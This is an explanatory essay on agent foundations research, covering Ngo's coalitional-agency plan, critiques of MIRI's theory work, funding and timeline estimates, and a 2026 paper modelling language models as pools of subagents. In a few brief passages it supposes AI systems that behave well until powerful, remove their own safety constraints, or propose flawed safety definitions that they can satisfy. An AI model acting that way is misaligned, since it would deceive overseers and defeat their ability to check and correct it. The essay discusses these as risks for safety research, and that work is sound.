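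Ngo's other choices are consistent with putting conceptual clarity first. As a mentor at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, he requires only that participants aim for "a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting". He writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that his research has lately moved towards much more foundational questions than he had expected.

MIRI gives curiosity a smaller role than Ngo does. According to *Embedded Curiosities*, intellectual curiosity is a useful habit but not the ultimate reason for choosing these problems. People who think only about practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion, whereas curious people go back and check the premises. On this view, MIRI would have to find other work if the plan stopped making sense, while Ngo would carry on.

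Wanting to understand something can be a perfectly good reason for Ngo to spend his own time on this research. But it is not a step in a theory of change, so it gives a funder who wants safer AI no reason to pay for the work.

One can turn his rule of thumb into a theory of change by applying it to research as a whole. Fundamental work often pays off in ways that nobody foresaw. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of number theory, and since the 1970s people have used it to encrypt messages. So a society might do well to fund some fundamental research without requiring researchers to explain how each project will lead to an application. But this supports number theory as much as the study of agency, and it gives no reason to expect the payoff by a particular date, while Soares's argument is about a deadline. Showing that clarity about agency should come before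 other safety work and before very powerful AI still requires Soares's four steps or something like them.

Ngo has another reason, which concerns consequences. He thinks work aimed at a principled understanding is more reliably beneficial than work that patches current systems, much of which may do harm or make no difference. To him, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks compute what they do) are almost the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good.

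Soares was less sure about his own field. He wrote that a theory of alignable AI might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, in which case MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't by itself tell a picture of a cat from one of a dog but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, a clearer theory of agency could also help people build more powerful systems before anyone can aim them. MIRI decided to keep most new results private by default, partly for this reason. Even a fundamental theory that let people read an AI's motivations from its activations might be of either kind.

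Ngo's plan and his love of fundamental knowledge also lead to different work. Someone who mainly wanted the search to succeed would look for a theory that soon yields measurable patterns, even if it was ugly and covered only language models, while someone who mainly wanted to understand agency might spend years on a beautiful theory that yields none. When a reader asked Ngo whether he meant to generalise from experiments or extend pure mathematics, he said he was mostly extending the mathematics.

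## The demand for results in trained networks

Most critics of this research agree that people are confused about agency, but they doubt that theorists who rarely work with trained networks will resolve the confusion in a way that anyone can apply to those networks. Daniel Dewey explained this doubt carefully in 2017, when he led the technical AI safety work of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had already made a grant to MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's theoretical research. Dewey agreed that the existing formal theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that some mistakes in the design of an advanced AI would be catastrophic. But he put the chance that the research would be very helpful at about 10%.

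### The missing precedent

Dewey understood MIRI to be looking for sets of axioms that would completely describe each aspect of good reasoning. He could not find a case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system.

One of his main examples was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how its surroundings work. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. No computer can run it, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish.

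Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned a variety of games from scratch. Two accomplished machine learning researchers also told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he was asking for more than inspiration. One can describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of AIXI's way of predicting without learning anything about how that network will fail. The approximation may not keep AIXI's attractive properties.

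Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and searching trees of possible moves, so people who knew those ideas gained little from it. He preferred to cite Bayes, Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and noted that Bayesian justifications are useful in modern machine learning.

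This is a fair reply, but it supports a more modest kind of theory. When Burns and colleagues searched a language model for beliefs, they used one old equation from probability theory and did not need a complete account of rational belief. Dewey's objection therefore matters little for Garrabrant, who offers separate techniques, but it is more serious for Ngo, whose plan begins with a general theory.

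John Wentworth attributes the lack of precedents to the gap between theory and practice. He thinks it is very hard to cross the first few times and much easier afterwards, just as solid-state devices became easier to invent once the first field-effect transistor worked. He also counts crossing the gap as part of removing confusion, because people whose theory fails in practice are still confused. So he accepts the critics' standard and asks for more time to meet it. But critics would see the same lack of precedents if the approach never worked.

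Dewey also gave weight to other experts' views. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Some found parts of the work novel and impressive, but the reviews gave Dewey and his colleagues the tentative impression that the work could do little to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He had some reason to distrust this kind of evidence, because MIRI's decision theory had won few advocates among philosophers, even though the few he knew to have seriously evaluated it had persuaded him that it was a significant advance. MIRI works outside universities and writes in an unusual style, which may put academics off. But he doubted that this explained the computer scientists' response, since they had described the papers accurately and had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed.

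### Errors that accumulate

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in an exchange with Demski around 2020 that too many steps separate theories of rationality from working AI. He compared such theories with software, where a programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the processor. Other programmers can build on that code, and others on theirs, until they have built a search engine. A theory that is only roughly right can't support that many layers, because its errors carry over into everything built on it.

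Shah granted that an imprecise theory can help with the level directly above it. For example, someone who understands natural selection can see why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But he thought real advanced AI systems were at least two levels above MIRI's theories, with machine learning in between, and that those theories would always be imprecise. He said he held this view with weak confidence.

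Suppose each of the four steps in Ngo's plan (the theory, the search, the maps and the monitoring) has a 50% chance of success if the steps before it succeed. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With 80% at each step it would be 41%, and with 90% it would be 66%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also counts only complete success, although finding subagents in a network would be a major result even if nobody went on to monitor them.

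Demski answered that biologists built the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives, on the concept of evolutionary fitness, although nobody can write down the fitness of a given animal. He also said that people who work on computer security look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and do not usually need an exact model of an attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory makes it hard even to state them for a trained network.

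Another participant observed that designers can allow for errors. A computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail. For example, if three components each independently give a wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the designer has to know the error rate and that the components don't tend to fail together. Shah said he would be surprised if a mathematical theory of agency came with useful error bounds, since theories of why deep learning works on new data mostly lack them.

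His objection is strongest against anyone who wants to deduce from theory alone that an AI is safe. It is weaker against Ngo's plan, because experimenters could test the theory before relying on it, by looking in a network for a pattern the theory predicts. This defence depends on the theory predicting such a pattern, which it does not yet do.

Demski agreed with Shah that the theory might well not be ready in time to affect real systems. He worked on it anyway because he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it.

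### Messy minds

There may also be no neat theory to find. Rice and Manheim attribute this view to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy".

Ngo used to hold a similar view. In 2018 he compared momentum, which physicists can define in an equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists rely heavily on the concept of fitness, but they cannot calculate it from a few simple traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and he said his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to this view.

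Demski replied that he would also put rationality closer to fitness. He did not think this was a reason to give up, because fitness, though an untidy concept, has a place in the theory of evolution, and biologists without that theory should want it.

The Price equation shows how an exact theory can make use of a messy quantity. If offspring resemble their parents, the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next is

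Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. Suppose that half the birds on an island have 10-millimetre beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12-millimetre beaks and leave three. The covariance is 1 and the average number of chicks is 2, so the average beak grows by half a millimetre, from 11 to 11.5. The equation is exact, but using it requires counting the chicks, because their number can't be deduced from the beaks.

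A theory of subagents might work in the same way. Garrabrant's rule already specifies exactly how to combine parts once somebody has supplied their utilities and shares of power. The messy part would then be measuring these, and the theory would be useless for any network where nobody could measure them.

Ngo says that his position has since shifted "dramatically" and that he now endorses something very close to the view he criticised in 2018. He had once included a week on agent foundations in an AI safety course only as a compromise. He says he used to see the field as the study of agents with unlimited computing power, which he considers hardly relevant, but now sees that it also includes the study of idealised interactions between many agents. Working out his own ideas about coalitions made him more optimistic about conceptual progress in general. An informed critic's change of mind carries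 some weight, but Ngo says that theoretical work persuaded him, so his case does not give Dewey the kind of example he was looking for.

When Ngo published his plan, a reader put the old objection to him, expecting current neural networks to be "kludgy messes" without neat subagents.

A defender of the plan answered that a correct theory of powerful agents should fit AI systems better as they come to resemble powerful agents. The defender expected methods that take a network apart piece by piece to become less useful as AI advanced, because more capable networks would be harder to take apart. The defender added that if AI systems are converging on the structure the theory describes, it should already be clearly distinguishable from noise in today's language models.

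Without that addition, a theorist could blame any failed search on a network that was not yet capable enough. The addition commits the theorist to a trend, which experimenters could test by writing down a predicted pattern in advance and measuring how well it fits a series of increasingly capable models. They would need a baseline, such as the same networks before training.

Suppose the untrained networks fit the pattern 50% of the time. The defender would expect scores to rise across three successive models, for example from 53% to 58% to 66%. Scores of 58%, 57% and 58% would still show some structure, but they would count against the claim that the theory fits better as capability grows. Scores of about 50% throughout would count against the claim that the structure is already visible.

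The experimenters would also have to test a rival pattern, since larger models might fit almost any tidy description better than smaller ones do. They would have to measure capability separately from structure, for instance by the tasks a model can complete. If a model counted as a powerful agent only when it had the predicted structure, no result could contradict the theory.

### What else the researchers could be doing

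Researchers who work on subagents could instead run experiments, which can also remove confusion, often faster than theory. In 2013, for example, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify its contents. This showed, without a theory of vision, that a network could score well on ordinary photographs without recognising objects as people do. The general argument is that research on the safety of machine learning also clears up confusion about minds and agency. Rice and Manheim trace it to a comment Ngo made in 2020, before he changed his mind.

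Dewey gave research like MIRI's about a 20% chance of significantly helping if it matured and people did little other alignment research. He had lowered his estimate to this because he had doubts about applying the theory and because it lacked advocates among AI researchers. He then halved it to 10% because he expected other research to make work like MIRI's unnecessary.

Dewey instead favoured training AI systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He borrowed an argument from Christiano that such training does not have to be perfect. A system needs only a very vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of its killing the user. If its idea of what people want is anywhere near right, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its idea will improve. Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory proved dangerous, some early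 systems would fail in ways that showed theory was needed.

Soares was less confident that people could repair foundations late. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies such text without checking its length can overwrite other parts of memory, and attackers still exploit this. The failures were easy to see, but by the time they appeared, much software depended on the choice. Dewey accepted that some failures would come without early warning, such as those of an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

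Kulveit has a different reason for wanting theory alongside training. Developers can tell a model in plain words to make what it reads less surprising, and have a model judge how well it does. Or they can define surprise mathematically, for example as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its formula stays the same under heavy training, but a model's understanding of a word like "surprising" or "honest" may drift away from what people mean by it. Kulveit thinks training on feedback works today mostly because it is shallow compared with the training on text that comes before it. He hopes a theory of agents made of agents would let people specify more precisely how an AI's values should change. His argument will be much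 weaker if models keep a human understanding of honesty through much heavier training on feedback.

Dewey was still excited to support some of the theoretical work. Few others were likely to fund it, so a grant would make more difference there than in a popular field. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this work and was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

### Whether subagents are the right parts

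Someone could accept everything MIRI says about deconfusion and still think subagents are the wrong place to look for it. One reader told Kulveit that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind, and that computer scientists like the idea far more than neuroscientists do. The reader expected the first very capable AIs to have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but didn't expect any of those components to be much like an agent. Studying subagents might still lead to a useful analysis, but to this reader it seemed an inefficient way to get one.

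Kulveit expects such an AI to be composite, much like a human mind, and he adds that a whole can be an agent without being a powerful one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has some agency, though not much. Kulveit's own test could settle his disagreement with the reader, who is right about a component if people can predict its behavior just as well without ascribing beliefs and goals to it.

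The idea that one theory could cover every scale has critics. One considers a naive scale-free theory almost certain to leave out things people care about. Natural selection might explain why ants cooperate within a colony, since colonies survive or die out as units, and competition might explain why a company plans ten years ahead when no rival could bankrupt it sooner. Neither would explain how millions of people came to build a country and send rockets to the Moon. Another critic notes that the parts of an animal's body live or die together, unlike the members of a community, so the individual has a special status in evolution. Developers give a language model a similar status when they train it as a single unit.

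A defender can say that scale-free equations may contain different numbers at different scales. The parts of a body, for example, would have more closely aligned interests than the citizens of a state. That would be a good answer only if one set of equations worked for both, without theorists having to add new terms at every level.

The most detailed criticism of coalitional agency followed a talk Ngo gave at a 2025 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. The critic pointed out that some useful agents have no subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, and MC-AIXI-CTW keeps its beliefs separate from its reward. Ngo replied that his claim is about agents that have to form new concepts to act in the world, and that the simplest subagents can be plain maximisers. A subagent for picking up a cup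 might assign a value of 1 to holding it within the next second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking it over.

The critic also thought that successful coalitions stop looking like coalitions. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, but a casual observer takes it for a single jellyfish. On this view, strong optimisation turns subagents into mechanical parts. As evidence, the critic said that the best machine learning systems were not several agents joined together, and that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few of many specialised sub-networks, did not seem worthwhile. Several leading language models now use this design, which weakens the critic's example. But the design doesn't help Ngo much either, because the experts do not bargain and their behaviour can be explained without ascribing goals to them.

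The critic also suspected that a bargaining coalition would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let the leader maximise. Ngo answered that this would be very wasteful. Whether it is depends on the members' utility functions. If two subagents are dividing a cake and each gets utility √s from a share s, a random leader who takes everything gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while an equal split gives each about 0.71. If utility is proportional to the share, as in the Alice and Bob example that Ngo used against plain averaging, both methods give 0.5, so choosing a random leader wastes nothing.

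Ngo's main defence is that real agents cannot calculate everything. The chess program Stockfish can play moves that defy ordinary chess sense because it looks so far ahead. An agent in the real world cannot look that far ahead, so it needs a part that can object that a clever plan will probably fail, even if that part cannot find the mistake. Ngo accepts that coalitions and AIXI-like agents become alike in the limit of perfect optimisation, but he puts that limit well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

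This complicates the claim that a theory of subagents will fit better as AI becomes more capable. If Ngo is right, the fit should improve over a long range of capability, then decline as agents approach the ideal. A theorist who did not say in advance where the decline begins could explain away a poor fit by claiming the model is past that point. If networks went from messy to unified as they improved, without looking like coalitions in between, that would count against Ngo's account.

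The critic is now less confident that Bayesian theory is the best foundation for the field, but is still unconvinced by coalitions. Ngo says that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it is a meaningful theory, including a way to determine which structures subagents would settle on if they bargained over how to organise themselves.

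## The view that the work is sound but too slow

Someone can believe that a theory of subagents would be correct and useful to engineers, but decline to fund it because they expect very powerful AI to arrive first. They may expect the work to succeed in thirty years, when it will no longer matter. Dewey and Shah had a different objection, since they doubted that anyone could apply MIRI's theories to real systems. The best-known people to have acted on the view that the work is too slow are Soares and Yudkowsky, who had made the original case for the research.

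### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then switched in 2017 to new research directions that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this newer push, not agent foundations, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

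In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said this was because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than its staff expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one estimate of 52.

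Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she wanted more of it to support regulation, for example through safety standards. MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this. Her proposal would have given the theorists useful work to do within a few years.

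In June 2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which the team would have run itself while MIRI held its donations. They decided that parting made the most sense, and they called some of the team's work "stellar".

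The decision is weak evidence against research on agency in particular, because MIRI's leaders had lost hope in technical solutions generally. A critic who would rather see experiments on trained networks cannot cite the decision in favor of that preference.

But they were worried about more than the time left, since Bourgon also said that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was required. From outside, sound work that advances slowly looks much like work that will never produce a theory, because both yield few results a year. Anyone who calls the work sound but slow therefore needs separate evidence that it is sound.

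### Demski's search for money

Demski lost his job along with the rest of the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, published in August 2024, he says he had been out of work for a little over a month. MIRI's deliberations, and later his applications for jobs and grants, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had no funding yet, so he opened a page where readers could pay him monthly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he mostly intended to. He still thought that confusion about concepts such as human values was what held back AI safety.

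His main programme is about what he calls tiling. Roughly, a property tiles if an agent that has it will keep it whenever the agent can modify itself. If an AI would remove its own safety constraints given the chance, its developers have to make sure it never gets one. Demski also wants to know when a person can justifiably trust an AI without being able to predict its decisions, as one can trust a good chess program to win without knowing its moves.

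He gave a fuller account in a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He asked for $144,000 for a year, which would cover full-time work at $60 an hour and health insurance for two people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder of work on AI risk, had given him $10,000 in advance and then turned down his main application. The Long-Term Future Fund, another such funder, had not given him a definite answer. Readers were paying him about $2,000 a month. He wrote the request for December 2024 but found a private donor before posting it. He posted it about six months later so that the donor could send him $100,000 through the site.

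Demski could therefore continue, but almost alone. He knew of nobody else still working on tiling, apart from students he planned to take on. He later supervised four students through AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and they helped him improve his latest paper.

Part of his plan concerns subagents. MIRI's logical induction uses an imaginary market where traders bet on unproved mathematical statements. Demski wants to give the traders values as well as beliefs. He also wants a guarantee that the outcome is not catastrophic for any of the parties an AI serves. An earlier result by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, guarantees only that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Giving Alice a whole cake and Bob none meets that standard, because Bob could gain only at her expense.

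Demski thought he was close to solving an earlier part of the plan, which combines decision theory with uncertainty that one can reduce just by thinking longer. Yet he could imagine finishing all of it without learning much about when people can trust AI. He says the biggest problem with his research is slow progress, and that abstract work like this often takes decades to reach an application.

Some of the slowness came from how MIRI worked. It had kept most new results private by default since 2018, and Demski thinks this secrecy slowed the research significantly by cutting off feedback. He recalls an assumption that "something would happen" if the team found something good enough, though it was unclear to him what. The team's past pace is therefore a poor guide to what a larger group working in public could do. Demski thinks more people, especially very talented ones, might help significantly.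 But their help would be limited if Soares is right that some confusions can't be resolved until others are.

### How long is too long

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on dates. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, and that there is an even chance of its arriving within m years. The chance that a theory needing t years is ready first is then

2^(−t/m)

The middle column below uses MIRI's median of nine years, and the last column uses a median of four.

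| Years the theory needs | Ready first if the median is 9 years | Ready first if the median is 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 42% |
| 10 | 46% | 18% |
| 20 | 21% | 3% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.6% |

A twenty-year project goes from a reasonable gamble to a very poor one when the median estimate falls from nine years to four. MIRI's researchers gave their estimates in 2023, so about three of the nine years had passed by late 2026.

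Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) collected statements by the heads of AI companies about when AI would fully automate AI research and development. The dates ranged from mid-2027 to 2035, and OpenAI's was March 2028. Someone who believes these dates will find it hard to justify work that takes decades, although AI that can do this might not be dangerous straight away, and companies that are raising money have a reason to sound confident.

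Even a 3% chance can be worth pursuing if the alternatives are no better and the work takes few resources. Demski sees little hope in other safety work without more clarity about agency, so the prospect of a theory arriving late does not make other work more attractive to him. Dewey expected other methods to solve most of the problem, so he would draw the opposite conclusion from the same table.

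The table also treats a theory as useless until it is complete. This is roughly right for Ngo's plan, because all its later steps depend on the theory, but wrong for Garrabrant's rule, which people can already use to think about bargaining between parts. A definition that prevents one particular mistake is useful as soon as researchers learn it.

### How much the field shrank

The number of people working on agent foundations at dedicated organisations probably fell by about half in 2024, while technical AI safety as a whole kept growing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 620 in 2025. It lists MIRI's agent foundations work as having ten people and closing in 2024. The three remaining groups in the same category were Dovetail with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one, which together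 made up about 1.3% of the 2025 total.

These numbers are rough and probably overstate the decline. The count treats all of MIRI's technical research as agent foundations and as closed, although MIRI had said in January 2024 that it would continue some technical research. It also leaves out Demski and Garrabrant, who did not stop working on these problems when they left. One reader objected that the analysis counts only people at AI safety organisations, and so misses many who do such research elsewhere, particularly at universities.

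Estimates for single groups can be just as imprecise. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed Dovetail as having one to ten people. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, wrote to correct this and put the average for the year at two. A group could grow tenfold or lose nearly everyone and still fall within the listed range.

The same review is the best source on money. It lists the publicly announced funding for each line of research in 2023 and 2024.

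| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff | Announced funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of realistic agents) | 3 | $123,000 |
| Dovetail (formal definitions of agency and structure) | 2 | $60,000 |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (an AI goal defined entirely in mathematics) | 1–10 | $55,000 |
| Hierarchical agency (Kulveit's and Ngo's area) | 1–10 | No figure given |
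| Heuristic arguments (formal explanations of what networks do) | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
| AI control (safe use of AI that may be working against its users) | 9 | $6.4 million |

The top three rows add up to $238,000. AI control received about 27 times as much, with a staff of similar size. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the backer of hierarchical agency but gives no amount, and the table omits whatever MIRI spent on Garrabrant's team.

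Research on heuristic arguments is also theoretical, but it is about trained networks, and the people working on it raised far more money than those who study agents in the abstract. The funding gap fits the critics' preference for results that apply to real systems. It does not prove that funders shared the critics' reasons, because the groups may have asked for very different sums.

Arb Research stopped collecting public funding totals, so its figures can't extend the comparison into 2025. Its lists of papers don't show whether output rose or fell either. The review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb Research says on its *Methodology* page that this was partly because the field had grown and partly because "we looked harder". It also redrew the categories, which makes the lists harder to compare across years.

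Losing one team can still matter a lot in a field this small, especially since AI companies have little reason to replace it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identifies safety by design and multi-agent safety, which concerns how several AIs interact, as areas where companies publish few or no papers and will probably not gain much more incentive to publish. Progress in these areas may therefore depend on governments, charities and universities.

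### New work in 2025 and 2026

Research on agency continued after the team broke up. Arb Research's review of the year to the end of November 2025 lists ten papers and posts under agent foundations, six under the learning-theoretic agenda and four under tiling. These 20 are about 2.5% of the links in the review, which has 44 links for sparse coding, a single technique for finding readable features inside networks.

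Counting only the theory categories would miss much of the work on subagents. Arb Research added a section for research that starts from many agents instead of one. One category in that section covers alternatives to treating an AI as a single agent, including work on the separate drives within one AI. It has thirteen entries, and Ngo is among the researchers named. The growth analysis also includes Softmax, a three-person organisation founded in 2025 to work on multi-agent alignment.

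Also in 2025, Ngo proposed coalitional agency and defended it at a conference at Carnegie Mellon. A 2026 paper contains theorems about subagents that combine their beliefs by logarithmic pooling. The research therefore continued after MIRI withdrew, but researchers lost an employer that had paid several of them to do it for years without requiring them to keep winning new grants.

### What a halt would be for

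MIRI's new strategy could answer the objection that the work is too slow, because theorists would have more time if governments halted the development of smarter-than-human AI. Early in 2024, Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, said that MIRI hoped for a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". A reader of the June newsletter, which announced the team's departure, asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research that the pause was meant to allow.

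In the simple model, a halt would have a large effect. A theory that needs twenty years has a 21% chance of being ready first if the median is nine years. If an effective halt covered fifteen of those years, only five would carry any risk, and the chance would rise to 68%. But a halt may be unlikely. If the chance of one is 10%, the theory's overall chance rises only to about 26%.

That small gain may not matter much to MIRI. If its leaders think humanity will probably not survive without a halt, they should mainly ask what would be useful if one happens, and research on agency looks much better in that case. MIRI also wants the halt to last until people understand the relevant phenomena far better and have good reason to trust that understanding. Bourgon adds that regulators may struggle to tell when people have reached that point. A clear theory of agency could help them decide, and unless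 someone works on one, the halt will have no obvious end.

MIRI could answer that the halt has to come first and that theory takes staff time away from achieving it. This is a good reason not to pay for the team out of general funds, but a weaker reason to refuse fiscal sponsorship, which would have let donors pay for the team directly. Under sponsorship, MIRI would still have had to handle the administration and might have competed with the team for donations. MIRI did not explain in the newsletter why it rejected this option.

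Theorists could also wait for a halt before starting work, but by then many of them might have found other careers. Demski says that research on tiling includes many unpublished results and ideas, which others would have to rediscover if nobody wrote them up. Soares's case for starting early also applies, although a ten-year head start matters less if the halt lasts fifty years.

Soares and Yudkowsky have a more unusual reason for waiting. They believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people. The reader who questioned the decision had thought of this, and replied that one would want to give those people as much earlier work as possible. The faster they worked, the less this would help. If they could redo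 ten years of today's research in six months, already having it would save them only six months.

### AI that proves theorems

Demski says in his request that AI may soon be good enough to speed up this kind of research significantly, but that it may be too late by then. Such a speedup has become more plausible since he wrote this. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems now produce original mathematics.

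How much time this saves depends on which parts of the work AI can do. If a project would take people T years, and AI does a fraction a of it s times faster, the project takes

T(1 − a + a/s)

Suppose a theory of subagents would take twenty years, with half the time spent finding the right definitions and half spent proving things about them. If AI made the proofs a hundred times faster but didn't speed up the search for definitions, the project would still take 10.1 years.

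Definitions are harder to hand over to an AI than proofs, because no program can check that a definition is the right one. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so people can trust a long proof that they have not read. But suppose an AI defines a subagent as any part of a system whose behaviour maximises some utility function. Every part fits this definition, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. The AI could then prove that every part of every neural network is a subagent, and Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about networks from it.

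AI could help with definitions too. A theorist might propose twenty definitions in a morning and have an AI look for absurd consequences like this one, which could save months of work. The theorist would still have to decide whether a definition without such consequences matches what people mean by a subagent. If AI makes proofs much easier, researchers should probably spend more of their time on definitions and on stating problems clearly, which Yudkowsky already expected to be the most useful part of the work.

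Machine proofs can also establish a result without making anyone less confused. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, even when neighbouring regions must have different colours. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians learned that the theorem was true but learned little about why. By Soares's standard, a theory of agency that people could use only by trusting a machine would not count as deconfusion.

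Engineers may not need that much understanding. If people had a clear definition of a safe system, and an AI proved that a particular system met it, they would have to understand the definition but not the proof. Letting the AI write the definition as well would be dangerous. An AI with its own aims could propose a flawed definition that it satisfied, and people who were still confused about agency might not notice the flaw.

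AI that speeds up mathematics may also speed up the development of more powerful AI, so researchers may have little time to use it. Suppose they get very good AI assistance two years before the first dangerous systems. They could then finish a project that needs twenty years of work in time only if people have to do less than a tenth of the thinking themselves. If choosing and checking definitions takes more than that, people have to do some of it before the assistance arrives.

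## What a theory of subagents proves about language models

Part of the mathematical theory that Ngo's plan begins with now exists. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, published at ICML, a major machine learning conference, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat a language model as a coalition of subagents and prove theorems about when every member benefits from belonging to it. Their theory is much more definite than Ngo's earlier sketch of coalitional agency, so it is easier to see what follows from it and what doesn't.

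### Subagents as probability distributions

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Lee and colleagues describe a subagent in the same way, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The outcomes can be next tokens, but the mathematics works for any finite list, such as types of reply. As in active inference, the distribution is both a prediction and a goal, so a subagent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability.

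Suppose a chatbot can reply in verse, with a joke, or plainly. One subagent has a slight taste for verse and gives the three replies probabilities of 8%, 2% and 90%. Another has a slight taste for jokes and gives them 2%, 8% and 90%. The coalition's probability for each reply is a weighted geometric mean of its members' probabilities, rescaled:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here o is an outcome, the weights β₁ to βₙ add up to one, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal weights, the geometric means are 4%, 4% and 90%. They total 98%, and dividing each by 0.98 gives about 4.1%, 4.1% and 91.8%.

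This is logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. It is Garrabrant's geometric expectation applied to one outcome at a time, with the members' weights in place of probabilities. Any member with positive weight can therefore veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, which isn't possible with ordinary averaging, or linear pooling.

The pool is also the best compromise among its members, in that it is the distribution P that minimizes the weighted average of the divergences D(P‖Pᵢ). This divergence becomes very large if the coalition often does something to which member i gives almost no probability, which explains the veto. Minimizing the weighted average of the reverse divergence, D(Pᵢ‖P), gives linear pooling instead.

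Lee and colleagues have another reason to expect logarithmic pooling in neural networks. The last layer of a language model computes a score for each possible next word, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If the scores are sums of contributions from several parts of the network, exponentiating turns each sum into a product, and the result is a logarithmic pool. This holds however the scores are split into sums, whether or not the pieces resemble agents.

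### When every member gains

To say whether a subagent benefits from the coalition, one has to give it a utility function. Lee and colleagues use the logarithm of its own probability, log Pᵢ(o), because training a language model maximises the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. They then compare the utility that a subagent expects when the coalition produces the outcome with the utility it expects when it acts alone. The difference is the welfare gap:

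Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

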